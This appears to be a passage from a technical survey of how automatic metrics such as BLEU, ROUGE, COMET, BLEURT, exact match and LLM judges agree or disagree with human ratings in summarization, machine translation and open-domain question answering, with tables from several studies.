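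For ROUGE-L the average tau was about 0.62, so roughly one pair of systems in five changed order between two draws, even though the systems and their summaries stayed the same. BLEU was less stable, at 0.38, while BERTScore and BLEURT were more stable, at 0.79 and 0.86. The two least similar ROUGE-L rankings were almost unrelated, with a tau of 0.04.

The results varied a lot between datasets. The average tau for ROUGE-L was 0.35 on GUMSum, which has one-sentence summaries of texts from 12 genres, and 0.99 on DUC2004, where summaries have at most 75 characters. Both tests ranked only four language models, and a single swapped pair changes tau by about 0.33, so neither figure is precise.

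Human summaries score low against each other, which helps explain the instability. *References Matter* treated each human summary as a system's output and compared it with the others, and the average ROUGE-L was between 25 and 29 on the three datasets. GPT-3 had scored 24.7 on CNN articles in the 2022 study. The references were different, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a low score was normal for a competent summary worded differently from the reference. When the original CNN/DM references were scored against the ten newer ones, they fell below nearly all the systems' summaries on the overlap metrics.

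Using several references makes the rankings steadier. On the CNN/DM articles, ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore with one, at least when each summary's score was its highest across the references. Zouhar and Bojar found that averaging scores over more references improved agreement with people, up to about seven references. Developers can also have a language model rewrite a reference in several ways. *Not All Metrics Are Guilty* (2023) found that this brought metrics closer to human ratings.

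Extra references help less when they share a style. Freitag and colleagues found that BLEU did no better with two standard references, both written in the unnatural style common in translations, than with the better one alone. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) found that even manual paraphrases gave only limited gains. Extra references can also make a ranking steadier without making it more accurate. On GUMSum, where all the systems were recent language models, ROUGE's scores for single summaries had little or no correlation with human ratings, and extra references did not help.

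Replacing a bad reference can therefore correct errors caused by its content, such as the negative correlation on XSum. But the new reference is still only one of many possible wordings, so an overlap metric will give a lower score to a good summary that is worded differently. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the facts in the two texts instead of the words.

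## Language models against dedicated translation systems

A dedicated translation system trains on large numbers of sentence pairs and only translates. A general language model learns to translate from training text in many languages, and users can prompt it with a request or a few examples. The two get their wording from different sources, as Systran and the statistical systems did in 2006, so BLEU could misrank them for similar reasons.

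*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) reviews the first comparisons, which gave mixed results. Prompted GPT models were competitive for languages with plenty of training text. In a test of 606 language directions, GPT-4 with eight examples in the prompt did about as well on such languages as NLLB, Meta's dedicated system for 202 languages, but much worse on languages with little text. Work by Vilar and colleagues on Google's model PaLM suggested that the quality of the examples in the prompt was the most important factor.

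As language models improved, their translations became harder to tell apart, and researchers needed both more careful human ratings and automatic scores that did not depend on shared words.

### How experts and learned metrics score translations

The most detailed human method is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator compares the output with the source text, marks each stretch that contains an error, and gives it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. In the usual scoring, a segment with $M$ major errors, $m$ minor errors and $p$ minor punctuation errors gets

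$$\text{MQM} = 5M + m + 0.1p,$$

and a lower score is better. WMT, the annual conference that runs the largest translation contest, mostly uses a simpler method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors and their severity but not their category, then choose a score from 0 to 100. Both methods judge a translation against the source, so an unusual but correct wording costs nothing.

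Expert ratings are still noisy. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) report in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that agreement on MQM scores for two language pairs was well below 0.667, the usual threshold for even tentative agreement. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) used 300 pairs of English–Russian translations to test how often raters agreed with professional linguists on which translation was better. Another linguist agreed 75.3 percent of the time. People with good English but no translation training agreed 65 to 68 percent of the time, depending on how the translations were presented. WMT's annotators agreed only 42.7 percent of the time. They had marked just 12 percent of the errors that the linguists found, so they may often have given both translations the same score.

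Learned metrics are trained to predict such human ratings. The widely used COMET-22 starts from a pretrained multilingual model that turns the source, the output and the reference into vectors. Its developers trained it on human ratings, mainly from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019. MetricX also predicts a single score, XCOMET marks errors as well, and CometKiwi needs no reference. A learned metric can give a high score to a correct translation that shares few words with the reference. But what it learns depends on the systems and languages in its training data, and its judgments are much less reliable than an expert's. In the test by Popov and colleagues, the largest version of XCOMET agreed with the linguists 58.3 percent of the time.

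### Base and chat models under BLEU and COMET

In *On Temperature-Constrained Non-Deterministic Machine Translation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 22 systems translate 2,074 English sentences into Chinese and scored the output with 15 automatic metrics. Four were dedicated translation systems (mBART and three sizes of NLLB), and the rest were language models.

No two metrics rank the 22 systems in the same order, but swapping a single pair out of 231 is enough to make two rankings differ. Calculations from the published scores show that BLEU and COMET agree on 211 pairs, disagree on 19 and tie on one, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.83. When a dedicated system is compared with a language model, the two metrics disagree on only one of 72 pairs. The best dedicated system, mBART, had a BLEU of 31.4 and a COMET of 80.8, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had 37.6 and 83.7. These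 dedicated systems are several years old, though, and the comparison would be closer with newer ones.

Seven of the 19 disagreements between BLEU and COMET involve a base model (pretrained only) and a chat model (also trained to follow instructions). In all seven, BLEU is higher for the base model and COMET is higher for the chat model. The table shows the newer models for which Wang and colleagues tested both versions.

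| Model | BLEU, base | BLEU, chat | COMET, base | COMET, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 37.6 | 35.6 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 44.2 | 42.1 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.0 | 39.4 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 48.5 | 45.9 | 86.9 | 86.8 |

All four models scored 2.0 to 4.6 BLEU points lower with chat training, while COMET rose slightly for two of them and fell slightly for the other two. Someone who read only the BLEU scores would conclude that chat training had made all four clearly worse at translating.

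Differences in the prompts also weaken the comparison. The base models were given five example translations and the chat models none, so the base models may have picked up the expected style from the examples. Without human ratings, the scores cannot establish which metric was right.

Another metric, SentTrans, was plainly wrong to give its highest score to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of the older Llama 2. COMET ranked that model last and BLEU ranked it second to last, and its output was often far too long or badly formatted. SentTrans compares the meaning of the output with the English source and uses no Chinese reference, so it may have given high scores to answers that contained a lot of English. Comparing meaning instead of counting words therefore does not guarantee a better ranking.

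### One translator before and after preference learning

A cleaner test uses the same model and changes only its training. Zhu, Trenous and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on about 30,000 sentence pairs from earlier WMT contests, then trained it further on human ratings.

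For the second step, they took 1,100 source sentences in each of four directions, from English to German and Chinese and the reverse. Each sentence had five translations, the reference and four by the fine-tuned model. Two professional translators scored every translation from 1 to 6. The references scored highest on average, but in 21 percent of cases the model's main translation scored higher than the reference. In one case, the German source described a meeting of car enthusiasts in Nuremberg's Südstadt district, which the reference mistranslated as "a city south of Nürnberg" and the model translated correctly.

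The training raised the probability of better translations relative to worse ones. With two translations $y_1$ and $y_2$ of a source sentence $x$, where people scored $y_1$ higher by $d$ points, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)^d}{\pi(y_1 \mid x)^d + \pi(y_2 \mid x)^d} = -\log \sigma\!\left(d \cdot \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a translation. This resembles the loss for the reward model in the Reddit study, except that the translator's own log probability takes the place of a separate reward. The factor $d$ keeps the training from overreacting to small differences. If the model finds both translations equally likely, the push to separate them is proportional to $d$, so two nearly equal translations stay close together. With five translations, the method applies the same idea to the best against all the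 others, then to the second best against the remaining three, and so on.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated the model after each stage on two test sets, FLORES-200 and one from the 2022 WMT contest. The table shows averages over the four directions.

| Stage | BLEU, WMT22 | COMET, WMT22 | BLEU, FLORES | COMET, FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 22.11 | 80.20 | 26.39 | 83.76 |
| After fine-tuning on references | 26.39 | 81.25 | 31.10 | 85.00 |
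| After preference learning | 26.81 | 83.00 | 30.47 | 86.30 |

Fine-tuning on references raised BLEU by more than four points on both test sets, but COMET by little more than one. Preference learning hardly changed BLEU on WMT22 and lowered it on FLORES, but raised COMET by at least as much as fine-tuning had. BLEU and COMET use different scales, so only the gains within each metric are comparable. Almost all of the improvement in BLEU came from fine-tuning, whereas at least half of the improvement in COMET came from preference learning.

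Human ratings are available for WMT22 and support COMET. As a control, Zhu and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned translator on the references for the same 4,400 sentences instead of the ratings. This separates the effect of the preference data from the effect of having more data.

| Direction | BLEU, fine-tuned | BLEU, more references | BLEU, preferences | Human gain over fine-tuned | Human gain over more references |
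|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 29.26 | 31.12 | 30.63 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| English–German | 25.70 | 24.72 | 24.63 | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| English–Chinese | 29.98 | 30.07 | 31.52 | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Chinese–English | 20.61 | 20.38 | 20.44 | 5.7% | 3.5% |

People rated the preference-trained model higher in all eight comparisons, each time by more than the margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. COMET also scored it higher in all eight. BLEU scored it lower in four, so BLEU's rankings in this test were no better than chance. Two of those four comparisons were with the fine-tuned model (English–German and Chinese–English), and the other two were with the model that saw more references (German in both directions).

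Most of the reversals are small, with the largest at 1.07 BLEU points and two below 0.2. BLEU mainly failed to reflect an improvement that people could see, which would matter most to a developer deciding whether preference learning was worth the cost. However, the human raters used the same scoring rubric as the people who had rated the training data, which may have favoured a model trained on that rubric.

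BLEU probably fell no further because the training still used the references. They were usually among the best of the five translations, so raising the probability of good translations often raised the probability of the reference. Preference training without references could move the model's wording further from them.

The same data improved other models too. Mistral-Instruct, another chat model, had higher COMET scores in all four directions after training on preferences than after training on the extra references. Its BLEU scores were lower in the two directions with German, as they were for Vicuna. For the multilingual model BLOOMZ, both metrics were higher after preference training in every direction. People did not rate either model's translations.

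### Literal translations and better ones

One reason for such reversals is that a model's most probable translation tends to be literal. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence saying that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom for something one could see coming. The model's most probable translation was "The outbreak came 'with announcement'". Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and the model assigned their translations much lower probabilities. Literal wording is also more likely to match the references, which are often somewhat literal themselves, as the 2020 study of paraphrased references suggested.

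Freitag and colleagues tested the effect by changing how a translator picks its output, without training it again. Their dedicated system normally used beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. Instead, they drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from the model and used a metric to choose among them. If $H$ is the set of candidates and $u(h,y)$ is the metric's score for $h$ with $y$ as its reference, the system outputs

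$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{y \in H} u(h,y).$$

Minimum Bayes risk decoding treats every candidate as a possible reference and keeps the one with the highest average score. It works with any metric that compares two texts. The table shows results for English–German, where professional translators marked errors with MQM. YiSi compares word vectors, much as BERTScore does. BLEURT is a learned metric, and its scores here come from the newer of its two versions.

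| Translation | BLEU | BLEURT | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.388 |
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.030 |
| Chosen with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.855 |
| Chosen with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.139 |
| Chosen with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.445 |
| Chosen with BLEURT, older version | 29.2 | 77.1 | 1.571 |
| Chosen with BLEURT, newer version | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.661 |

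Choosing translations with the newer BLEURT lowered the BLEU score by 8.9 points compared with beam search, a drop that would normally rule out a translation system. But the professional translators marked significantly fewer errors in the translations it chose. All six machine outputs came from the same trained model, so differences in training data or model size cannot explain the result.

The six outputs form 15 pairs. BLEU ranks eight of them in the wrong order, and these are exactly the pairs that compare a BLEURT-chosen output with one of the other four. It ranks six of the remaining seven correctly, and the seventh is a tie. Some of the correct rankings rest on a difference of 0.1 points, so luck may have helped.

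Prompts can have a similar effect. Lai and Li had GPT-5.2 translate four Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese, sometimes with a plain request and sometimes with a brief describing the translator's role and where the text would appear. BLEU and BERTScore were highest for the plain request. Two bilingual annotators who marked errors gave the translations made with the brief 8.66 out of 10 and those made with the plain request 7.84. The more detailed prompts had mainly reduced awkward phrasing, which comparison with a single reference can hardly measure. With only four editorials, the size of the difference is uncertain.

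### Systems that optimise the learned metrics

Newer metrics that might replace BLEU can also produce wrong rankings. When a system used BLEURT to choose among 1,000 candidate translations, its output scored 79.0 on BLEURT, above the human translation's 75.6, although the experts gave the output more than four times as many error points. BLEURT had ranked the human translation above the output of ordinary beam search, as the experts did. It overrated the chosen output because searching many candidates for a high BLEURT score finds good translations and also translations that BLEURT scores too highly.

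Metrics other than BLEURT showed the same effect. In both English–German and German–English, each of the five metrics that Freitag and colleagues used to choose translations gave its highest score to the translations chosen with it. In English–German, choosing with YiSi raised the YiSi score but led to more marked errors than beam search. In German–English, however, the experts found fewer errors in the output chosen with the newer BLEURT than in the human translation (0.272 against 0.447 points), so BLEURT ranked the two correctly.

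This matters for contests because anyone can download a learned metric and build a system around it. Before the human ratings for the 2025 WMT contest were ready, its organisers published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025). They warned that it might favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and that some participants had optimised for the same metrics used in the ranking.

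The organisers tried to limit the problem by combining five scores. Three came from learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi) and two from LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which saw no reference. For each metric $m$, they rescaled the average score $x_s$ of system $s$ as

$$z_s^{(m)} = \frac{x_s^{(m)} - \text{median}^{(m)}}{\text{max}^{(m)} - Q_{25}^{(m)}},$$

where $Q_{25}$ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below. Leaving the bottom quarter out of the denominator keeps a few terrible systems from shrinking the differences among good ones. The organisers averaged the five rescaled scores with equal weights and stretched the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems.

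Averaging metrics cancels their errors only if they make different ones. The organisers noted that learned metrics correlate strongly with each other, and three of the five metrics in the average were learned. The warning named no systems, but the scores for English–Egyptian Arabic show the pattern one would expect from it. The first three systems in the table are contest entries, and the last two are general-purpose models that the organisers prompted themselves. MetricX gives an error score here, so a value closer to zero is better.

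| System | Combined rank | XCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| GemTrans | 3.4 | 0.345 | −6.0 | 69.6 | 73.0 |
| Yolu | 5.4 | 0.323 | −6.6 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.5 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 |

The learned metrics ranked all three entries above both general-purpose models, but both judges ranked them below. XCOMET even scored Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.267) lower than Gemma 3 (0.281), a much weaker open model from the same company. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5 and Gemma 3 63.3.

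In English–Czech, an entry called Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET score among the leading systems, but at least 29 systems scored higher when GPT-4.1 was the judge. It ended up in the middle of the combined ranking, at 8.6.

The LLM judges are not neutral either. GPT-4.1 judged its own translations in this contest, and LLM judges may favour text by language models. The organisers also noted that some participants used the same judging prompt as a reward while training their systems. A gap between learned metrics and LLM judges is therefore a sign that at least one of them is biased, but human ratings are needed to determine which.

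The organisers could not afford to have people rate every entry, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. For the other systems, the automatic rank became the official result. A metric's bias could thus determine which systems people evaluated. WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate all systems submitted to the next contest except obviously bad ones.

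Human ratings may still fail to separate the best systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) examined a sample of WMT's ratings for eight systems and found that seven did not differ significantly from one another. Other rating methods ranked the eight in different orders. If a metric reverses the human order of such close systems, that is weak evidence against the metric, because the human order is uncertain.

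### How overlap metrics did in the 2025 and 2026 contests

WMT also runs a contest for metrics. In 2025 it compared 48 automatic raters, including BLEU and chrF, with human ratings of about 20 translation systems per language pair. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were best at judging which of two systems is better overall. YiSi, chrF and BERTScore were best at judging which translation of a given segment is better, ahead of the learned metrics that had recently led.

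The success of chrF, an overlap metric, surprised the organisers, who called for further analysis. People rated only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, and the organisers measured that difference with chrF. This may have favoured chrF by selecting texts with the most differences it can detect. Noisy ratings may also have contributed, since they make the ranking of metrics less reliable. Most ratings were of the ESA kind, and Popov and colleagues found that WMT's annotators missed most errors that professional linguists marked.

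The result is consistent with the reversals in the preference-learning study. A metric can be good at identifying the better translation of a segment and still have a small, steady bias against one kind of system. Averaging over segments does not remove that bias.

Results from the 2026 contest are more favourable to language models as raters, but they do not discredit overlap metrics. *Hy-MT3* (2026), which describes a family of translation models, compares its own rating method with the contest's published results for eight language directions. The overlap metric chrF scored 0.890 and the best rater scored 0.924 on soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how well a rater chooses the better system and has a maximum of 1. All the raters based on large language models outperformed chrF, but they also outperformed COMET and XCOMET.

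The references had also changed. According to the task description from WMT (2026), they were machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected and checked. Such references probably resemble the output of current systems more than translations written from scratch would. This could help overlap metrics and favour the systems most similar to the one that produced the reference.

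Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) list four Czech translations of a sentence from the 2026 test data, with a human rating and an automatic score for each. The sentence describes someone, apparently a racehorse, "travelling beautifully". Google Translate used the word for going on a journey, and its version had the lowest human rating (70 percent) but the highest automatic score (86.0). GPT-5.6 Sol's version had a perfect human rating and an automatic score of 83.2. One sentence proves little, but errors like this separate strong systems once most sentences are easy for all of them.

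### Languages and texts outside the training data

Learned metrics are weakest where they have no human ratings to learn from. In the WMT25 ranking, Kocmi and colleagues did not trust them for Bhojpuri and Maasai. They used only chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words, although they considered it a poor predictor of human judgement in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in Bhojpuri, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led in Egyptian Arabic and Czech, came 21st out of 35. The change of metric could explain the lower rank, but Shy-hunyuan-MT may also be weaker in Bhojpuri.

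The evidence is clearer for Fongbe, a language spoken mainly in Benin, because people rated some of the translations. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared four language models. COMET, a learned metric, wrongly ranked the small model Qwen2.5-7B first. That model came last on the overlap metrics BLEU and chrF++, and did so badly that the researchers left it out of the human evaluation. BLEU agreed with the human raters in ranking Gemini first. For Hausa, which has more speakers, all the automatic metrics ranked Claude first, but people preferred GPT-4o.

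Learned metrics can work well even without fine-tuning data in the language being tested. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that MetricX and COMET agreed best with human judgments, although neither had been fine-tuned on Esperanto. BLEU was close to random for Spanish–Esperanto and moderately good in the other direction. In *PaliBench* (2026), which tests translation of Pali, a classical Buddhist language, against several human references, BLEU and chrF++ ranked the top six language models almost identically. COMET's ranking differed only slightly, for example by swapping two versions of Gemini. All the leading systems in PaliBench were prompted language models, so the metrics were not comparing different training methods and their rankings were less likely to diverge.

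Long documents are a further difficulty because developers usually validate learned metrics on single sentences. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) scored whole documents by nine systems and found that overlap metrics agreed with people more closely than learned metrics did. This may be partly because scores from metrics that use no reference spanned only 3 to 6 percent of their scale, so small fluctuations could change the order of the systems. Human scores spanned about 12 points out of 100, while BLEU and chrF scores spanned 12 and 10.

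Zouhar and colleagues responded to these problems with the Last Translation Benchmark. It has 3,456 difficult inputs in 109 languages, and each input's contributor also writes rules that a correct translation must satisfy. One English sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the Czech word for a female nurse. An LLM judge checks for that mistake using the contributor's rule, so it doesn't have to notice the problem unaided. The wording of the rest of the sentence doesn't affect the result, and neither does similarity to a reference translation.

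## Exact match in open-domain question answering

In open-domain question answering, a system gets a question without a passage to read, so it must find the answer in a large text collection or recall it from training. The usual score is exact match. In the comparison of twelve systems mentioned earlier, Kamalloo and colleagues found that exact match agreed poorly with human judgement. This was so even though many short factual questions have only one right answer, which might make word matching seem safer for them than for translation.

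### What people accepted

The researchers drew their 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the Natural Questions test set. The ten dedicated systems search Wikipedia and produce a short answer from the passages they find. InstructGPT answered from memory, once with only the question in its prompt and once with 64 question-answer pairs from the benchmark's training data added.

The twelve systems gave 1,490 different answers. Two of the study's authors judged each answer right or wrong and could use a search engine. They did not know which system had written an answer, or whether it was a reference answer, though an answer in a full sentence probably suggested InstructGPT. They disagreed on 202 answers, mostly for questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third person settled the disagreements.

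Kamalloo and colleagues also tried two automatic graders that compare meaning. One, BEM, is a small model trained on human judgments of whether two answers to a question are equivalent. The other was InstructGPT itself, which was given the question, a reference answer and the system's answer, and judged whether the system's answer was correct. The table shows scores for some of the systems, and Kendall's tau across all twelve.

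| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| Tau with people, all twelve | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.75 | – |

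EMDR² scored highest on exact match, but people accepted 8 more answers from InstructGPT with examples. The test had only 301 questions, so chance could explain that difference. The reversal is much clearer with DPR, which beat InstructGPT without examples by 33 points on exact match even though people accepted 38 fewer of DPR's answers.

Exact match fell short of human judgement by 13 to 22 points for the ten dedicated systems, and by 42 and 59 points for the two versions of InstructGPT. EMDR² and InstructGPT with examples differed by 2.7 points in human judgement, but their shortfalls differed by 22 points. Token F1 also ranked both versions of InstructGPT below all ten dedicated systems. Its tau was higher than that of exact match because it ordered the dedicated systems better.

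### One model with two prompts

The two InstructGPT rows are for the same model. Adding examples to the prompt more than doubled its exact-match score, from 12.6% to 33.9%, while its accuracy as judged by humans rose from 71.4% to 75.8%. That is 64 more exact matches but only 13 more correct answers, so most of the gain in exact match came from a change in how the model phrased its answers.

Training was the same in both cases, so training alone does not determine the size of the error. Prompting one model with examples and another without them can create a score gap of 20 points or more that has little to do with what the models know.

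The examples reduced the problem but did not remove it. Exact match missed 177 of InstructGPT's correct answers without examples and 126 with 64 examples. It missed 60 from EMDR², which had learned the benchmark's style from its training set, so the examples closed a little less than half of the gap between the two systems.

### Why correct answers failed to match

People accepted 493 answers that matched no reference, and Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause.

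- **Different wording, same meaning (50.3 percent).** Some answers were fuller, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Others used a synonym, another form of a name, or one word more or less, as with "citizens" and "ordinary citizens".
- **Incomplete answer lists (20.6 percent).** One question asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. The Postal Service is a correct answer, but it was not on the list.
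- **More or less detail (15.0 percent).** Both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" answer the question of when the flag got its fiftieth star.
- **Faults in the benchmark (about 14 percent).** Some questions were ambiguous and some references were wrong. One reference named the K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

Chat models tend to give fuller answers as a matter of style, so this lowers their exact-match scores far more than those of systems trained to answer in two words. An incomplete list of reference answers can lower any system's score, although a system trained on the benchmark may learn which of several correct answers its annotators tended to pick. The percentages do not show how much length alone lowered InstructGPT's score, because they pool the answers of all twelve systems and because, for long answers, the researchers classified only the part that answered the question.

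*CLEV* (2025), a study of ways to grade free-form answers, found that exact match accepted a wrong answer in at most 0.7 percent of cases but rejected a correct one in 17.0 to 34.7 percent. A match is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but many answers that don't match are also right. Developers can use these mismatches to find gaps in their lists of accepted answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early reading instruction, found valid answers missing from some of its lists when many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym.

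### Graders that accepted invented details

Both automatic graders ranked the systems much more like people did than exact match did. By calculation from the published scores, exact match put 24 of the 66 pairs of systems in the wrong order, and the LLM judge only 7. Six of those seven pairs include InstructGPT, and the other is between two of the ten dedicated systems.

The LLM judge and BEM both scored InstructGPT higher without examples in its prompt than with them, while people scored it higher with examples. Without examples, its answers were long, which gave it more chances to make up facts. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it gave a detailed answer about Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. The researchers found that 47 of the 86 answers people rejected in this setting contained claims no source supported. The LLM judge accepted 30 of those 47, and BEM accepted 18.

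Those 30 mistakes added 10 points to the judge's score for InstructGPT on 301 questions. Without them, the score would have been 67.1 instead of 77.1, just below the 67.8 the judge gave the same model with examples. This calculation favors the judge, because nobody counted how many invented answers it accepted when the model had examples.

GPT-4 did better as a judge, accepting 9 of the 47 and reaching a tau of 0.79. It still made some strange errors, such as rejecting "Jermaine Jackson" even though that was one of the question's reference answers.

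### Answers written as patterns

Another remedy is to keep word matching but make the reference answers more flexible. In CuratedTREC, a dataset based on a question-answering contest from the early 2000s, each answer is a regular expression, a pattern that can match several spellings. One pattern could accept both "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar".

Kamalloo and colleagues ran five of the dedicated systems and both versions of InstructGPT on 444 of these questions. Pattern matching ranked the dedicated systems in the same order as human judges did, and differed only in where it placed the two InstructGPT versions. The patterns were still too strict, with scores averaging 9.9 points below human judgement.

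The best entry in the 2002 contest, a heavily engineered statistical system, scored 88.1 percent by pattern matching and beat every modern system, but people rated both versions of InstructGPT above it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points. Patterns can remove much of the error that comes from spelling and format, but someone has to write one for every question and anticipate the variants.

### A second comparison with people

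Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with more questions, 3,020 from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They too judged the answers themselves. For automatic scoring, they required an exact match from FiD, a dedicated system that used DPR to find its passages. Language models write longer answers, so theirs only had to contain a reference answer.

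| System | Natural Questions: matching | Natural Questions: people | TriviaQA: matching | TriviaQA: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |

On Natural Questions, matching put FiD above ChatGPT-3.5 and people put it below, in spite of the more lenient rule for language models. The other nine pairs kept their order, and on TriviaQA all ten did. (The paper also prints a second set of human scores, with only 63.0 for ChatGPT-3.5. The precision and recall it reports for matching imply the 73.0 in the table.)

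The difference between the two benchmarks fits the earlier argument about unequal errors. On Natural Questions, exact match scored FiD 9.7 points too low and the language models 14.5 to 17.0 points too low. On TriviaQA, it scored all five systems 7.4 to 8.1 points too low, so the errors nearly cancelled when the systems were compared. TriviaQA's quiz questions may have fewer alternative correct answers than the search queries in Natural Questions.

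Wang and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 as a judge, and it did much worse than matching. On Natural Questions it ranked six of the ten pairs of systems in the wrong order and placed Bing Chat last, although people had placed it first. It correctly judged 90 percent of answers of up to 35 tokens but only 40 percent of the longest answers, those over about 175 tokens. FiD's answers averaged 5 tokens and Bing Chat's 50.

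This judge was text-davinci-003, the same model that had been too lenient in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues. Both teams had it grade its own answers to Natural Questions. The score it gave was 5.7 points above the human judges' score in the Kamalloo study and 6.7 points below it in the study by Wang and colleagues. The cause is uncertain because the teams used different prompts, questions and rules for the human judges, but the prompt clearly can matter. When Wang and colleagues prompted the judge to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 69.5 to 80.4 percent on Bing Chat's answers but fell from 93.6 to 90.2 percent on FiD's.

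### Grading short answers in 2025 and 2026

Developers of newer benchmarks try to avoid marking correct answers wrong by writing questions that have only one answer and using a language model to judge whether each response agrees with it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which combines both methods. The SimpleQA grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

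In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the questions, kept 1,000 of them and rewrote the grader's instructions. Many of the rules address the causes of false misses in the 2023 study. The grader judges only the part of a response that answers the question, and it accepts "San Francisco" where the reference is "San Francisco, California". Numeric references have an accepted range, so where the reference is 8,282 United Nations volunteers, any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 passes.

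To prevent models from gaming the test, the grader marks a response as not attempted if it lists several guesses without settling on one. Extra statements around a correct answer don't affect the grade unless they contradict the reference, so an invented detail usually goes unpenalized. This is reasonable for a test of one fact, but it means the test doesn't measure general truthfulness.

The best evidence for this kind of grading comes from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Language models answered questions from two difficult multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, without seeing the options. People and other models then graded the responses against reference answers. Recent models agreed with a human grader about as often as a second human did. On mathematics problems whose answers a program could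 check, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached an agreement of 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, reached 0.98 with the reference answers but only 0.72 without them.

Chandak and colleagues compared this method with multiple choice, not with exact match. They had to discard more than half of the questions, because many were too vague without the options or had several right answers. They did not test whether a model could fool the grader by answering vaguely or giving several answers.

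Studies of current models have found similar results. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested knowledge of obscure subjects. As a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human graders on 90 to 93 percent of answers and ranked four leading models in the same order. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) compared metrics with human ratings of 400 answers to questions in Telugu, an Indian language. On single answers, tau was 0.33 for exact match, 0.43 for token F1 and 0.77 for Gemini as a judge. Weaker judges can make the same mistakes as word matching. For example, Gemma-3-12B gave "March 23" its lowest mark because the reference spelled out the number.

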